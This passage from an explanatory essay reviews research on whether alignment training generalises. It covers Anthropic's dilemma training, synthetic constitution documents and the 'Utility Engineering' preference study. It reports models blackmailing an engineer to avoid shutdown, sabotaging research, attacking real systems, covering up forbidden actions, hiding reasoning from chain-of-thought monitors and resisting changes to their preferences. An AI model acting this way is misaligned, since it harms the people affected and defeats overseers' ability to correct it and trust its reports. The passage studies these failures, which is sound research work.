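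The number of subjects covered in training is a less convincing explanation, because training on health alone was enough to improve other areas. But a test on a new subject may still involve the same value. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their truthfulness training and a test of deception in coding may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty. If so, the model had already practised the value being tested and only had to apply it in a new setting. This overlap can't be the whole explanation either, since Korbak and colleagues' documents and tests both involved deception.

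### Teaching reasons

Documents can have a lasting effect under other conditions, as Anthropic found when it tried to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where they worked as agents, these models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The models could use tools competently but had hardly practised good behaviour while using them. As in CoinRun, the training had covered the skill more widely than the value.

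Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix this by training on more cases like the test. They generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept the responses in which it declined. They then varied how the responses were written and what they were about. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

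| Additional training | Approximate amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI system declines to do harm | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasoning about values | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

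The training responses that led to the 15% and 3% results recommend the same action. For the better set, the model wrote its responses with extra instructions about honesty, uncertainty and respect for human decisions, which were removed before training. Those responses were more likely to explain why the harmful option was wrong.

In the advice data, a user asks for help with an ethical problem and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer, without facing the dilemma itself or taking any action. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that was much more like the test. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on such audits, so a developer could mistake a narrow improvement for a general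 one.

The success of the advice data depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Without this step, training on the data only reduced the rate of harmful choices from 22% to 19%. The responses to the similar dilemmas weren't rewritten this way, so comparing the two kinds of data doesn't separate the effect of the situation from the effect of better responses. The results are good evidence that careful explanations matter, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar situations make better training data.

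#### Documents that did carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In other experiments, improvements from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

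These results seem to conflict with those of Korbak and colleagues, but the conditions were different. Many of Anthropic's documents described the character of the model itself, while OpenAI's described various fictional AI systems. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only success at reasoning tasks.

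The model's identity does seem to matter. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a version of the sabotage test that gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A model can therefore learn what Claude's values are without fully adopting them, which is the distinction Soares drew between knowing values and pursuing them.

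Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of teaching values, but did not compare them with ways of teaching skills. Explanations might be just as useful for skills. To test this, an experimenter could train one model on solved debugging problems like those in a test, and another on conversations in which an assistant explains to programmers how to find bugs. If training on explanations also transferred further than training on solved problems, its advantage would apply to teaching in general, not specifically to values.

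#### A more pessimistic judgement

Seven months after that work, in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic view from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now focuses on more immediate safety problems. It mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

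This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that an obvious form of alignment training helped little in cases unlike those it was trained on. Lindsey's judgement deserves some weight because it comes from people who investigate such failures. But it isn't a measurement, and it doesn't include an estimate of how often training in skills generalises poorly.

Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Some of OpenAI's tests look for deception in a model's written reasoning, so they may miss more deception in future models. A model could then appear to have kept its values in a new situation because its written reasoning no longer shows why it acted.

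### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices fit any utility function at all, whereas the experiments above compare a model's behaviour with goals or values that somebody intended. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, 20 times per pair, with each outcome listed first 10 times.

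They fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution. For outcomes x and y with means μ and variances σ², the probability that the model prefers x is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, this is Φ(0.71), or 76%. A larger variance brings the probability closer to 50%, so the formula can represent an outcome about which the model's choices are less predictable.

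Mazeika and colleagues then used the fitted utilities to predict choices on other pairs. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Cyclic preferences became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

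The researchers also found some evidence of these utilities inside the networks. They trained a linear layer to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's hidden states. The layer's utilities predicted the choices of a Llama model with one billion parameters at close to chance, but for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters they did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

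#### Problems with the measurement

A model may answer consistently without having goals of its own. A larger model may just understand the options better. Almost anyone would say that $5,000 is worth more than a coffee mug, and a model that has learned this from human text will give the same answer. Consistency would then rise with MMLU scores even if the model was only reporting what a typical person or assistant would choose.

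The format also makes preferences look more definite than they may be. The models could answer only "A" or "B", with no separate option for indifference or for a choice that made no sense. Repeating each question with the options swapped reveals answers that depend only on position, but not answers that depend on how the outcomes are worded. Short answers can also hide a model's knowledge, and Wen and colleagues suspected that this happened in their own experiment.

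The more serious problem is that a model's answers may not match its actions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. Larger models more often chose the option with the highest fitted utility, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so only 36.6% of the time. These were still questions about what the model would do, so the results don't show what it does when working as an agent.

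The study shows that models' choices become more consistent as their capabilities, measured by MMLU, increase. It does not test utilities or capabilities in unfamiliar situations, so it does not show which holds up better there.

#### Coherent but unintended

Even if larger models have increasingly coherent utilities, these need not be the ones their developers wanted. There are 500! ways to rank 500 outcomes without ties, a number with 1,135 digits, and every such ranking is free of cycles. Coherence rules out contradictory choices, but a model that consistently prefers cruelty to kindness can still be coherent. The CoinRun agent's choices largely fit a simple utility function that scores positions higher the further right they are. Training it to follow that function more consistently would make it miss the coin more often.

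Mazeika and colleagues found several preferences that developers are unlikely to have wanted. Some models valued the lives of people from different countries unequally, although they denied this when asked directly. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences. If this unwillingness affected how models act, those with coherent but mistaken utility functions would be harder to correct by retraining.

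Developers can change these utilities to some extent. Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate an assembly of citizens with backgrounds drawn from the US census, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, its answers to open-ended questions did not follow its stated preferences more closely. It chose the option with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, slightly less often than before the training.
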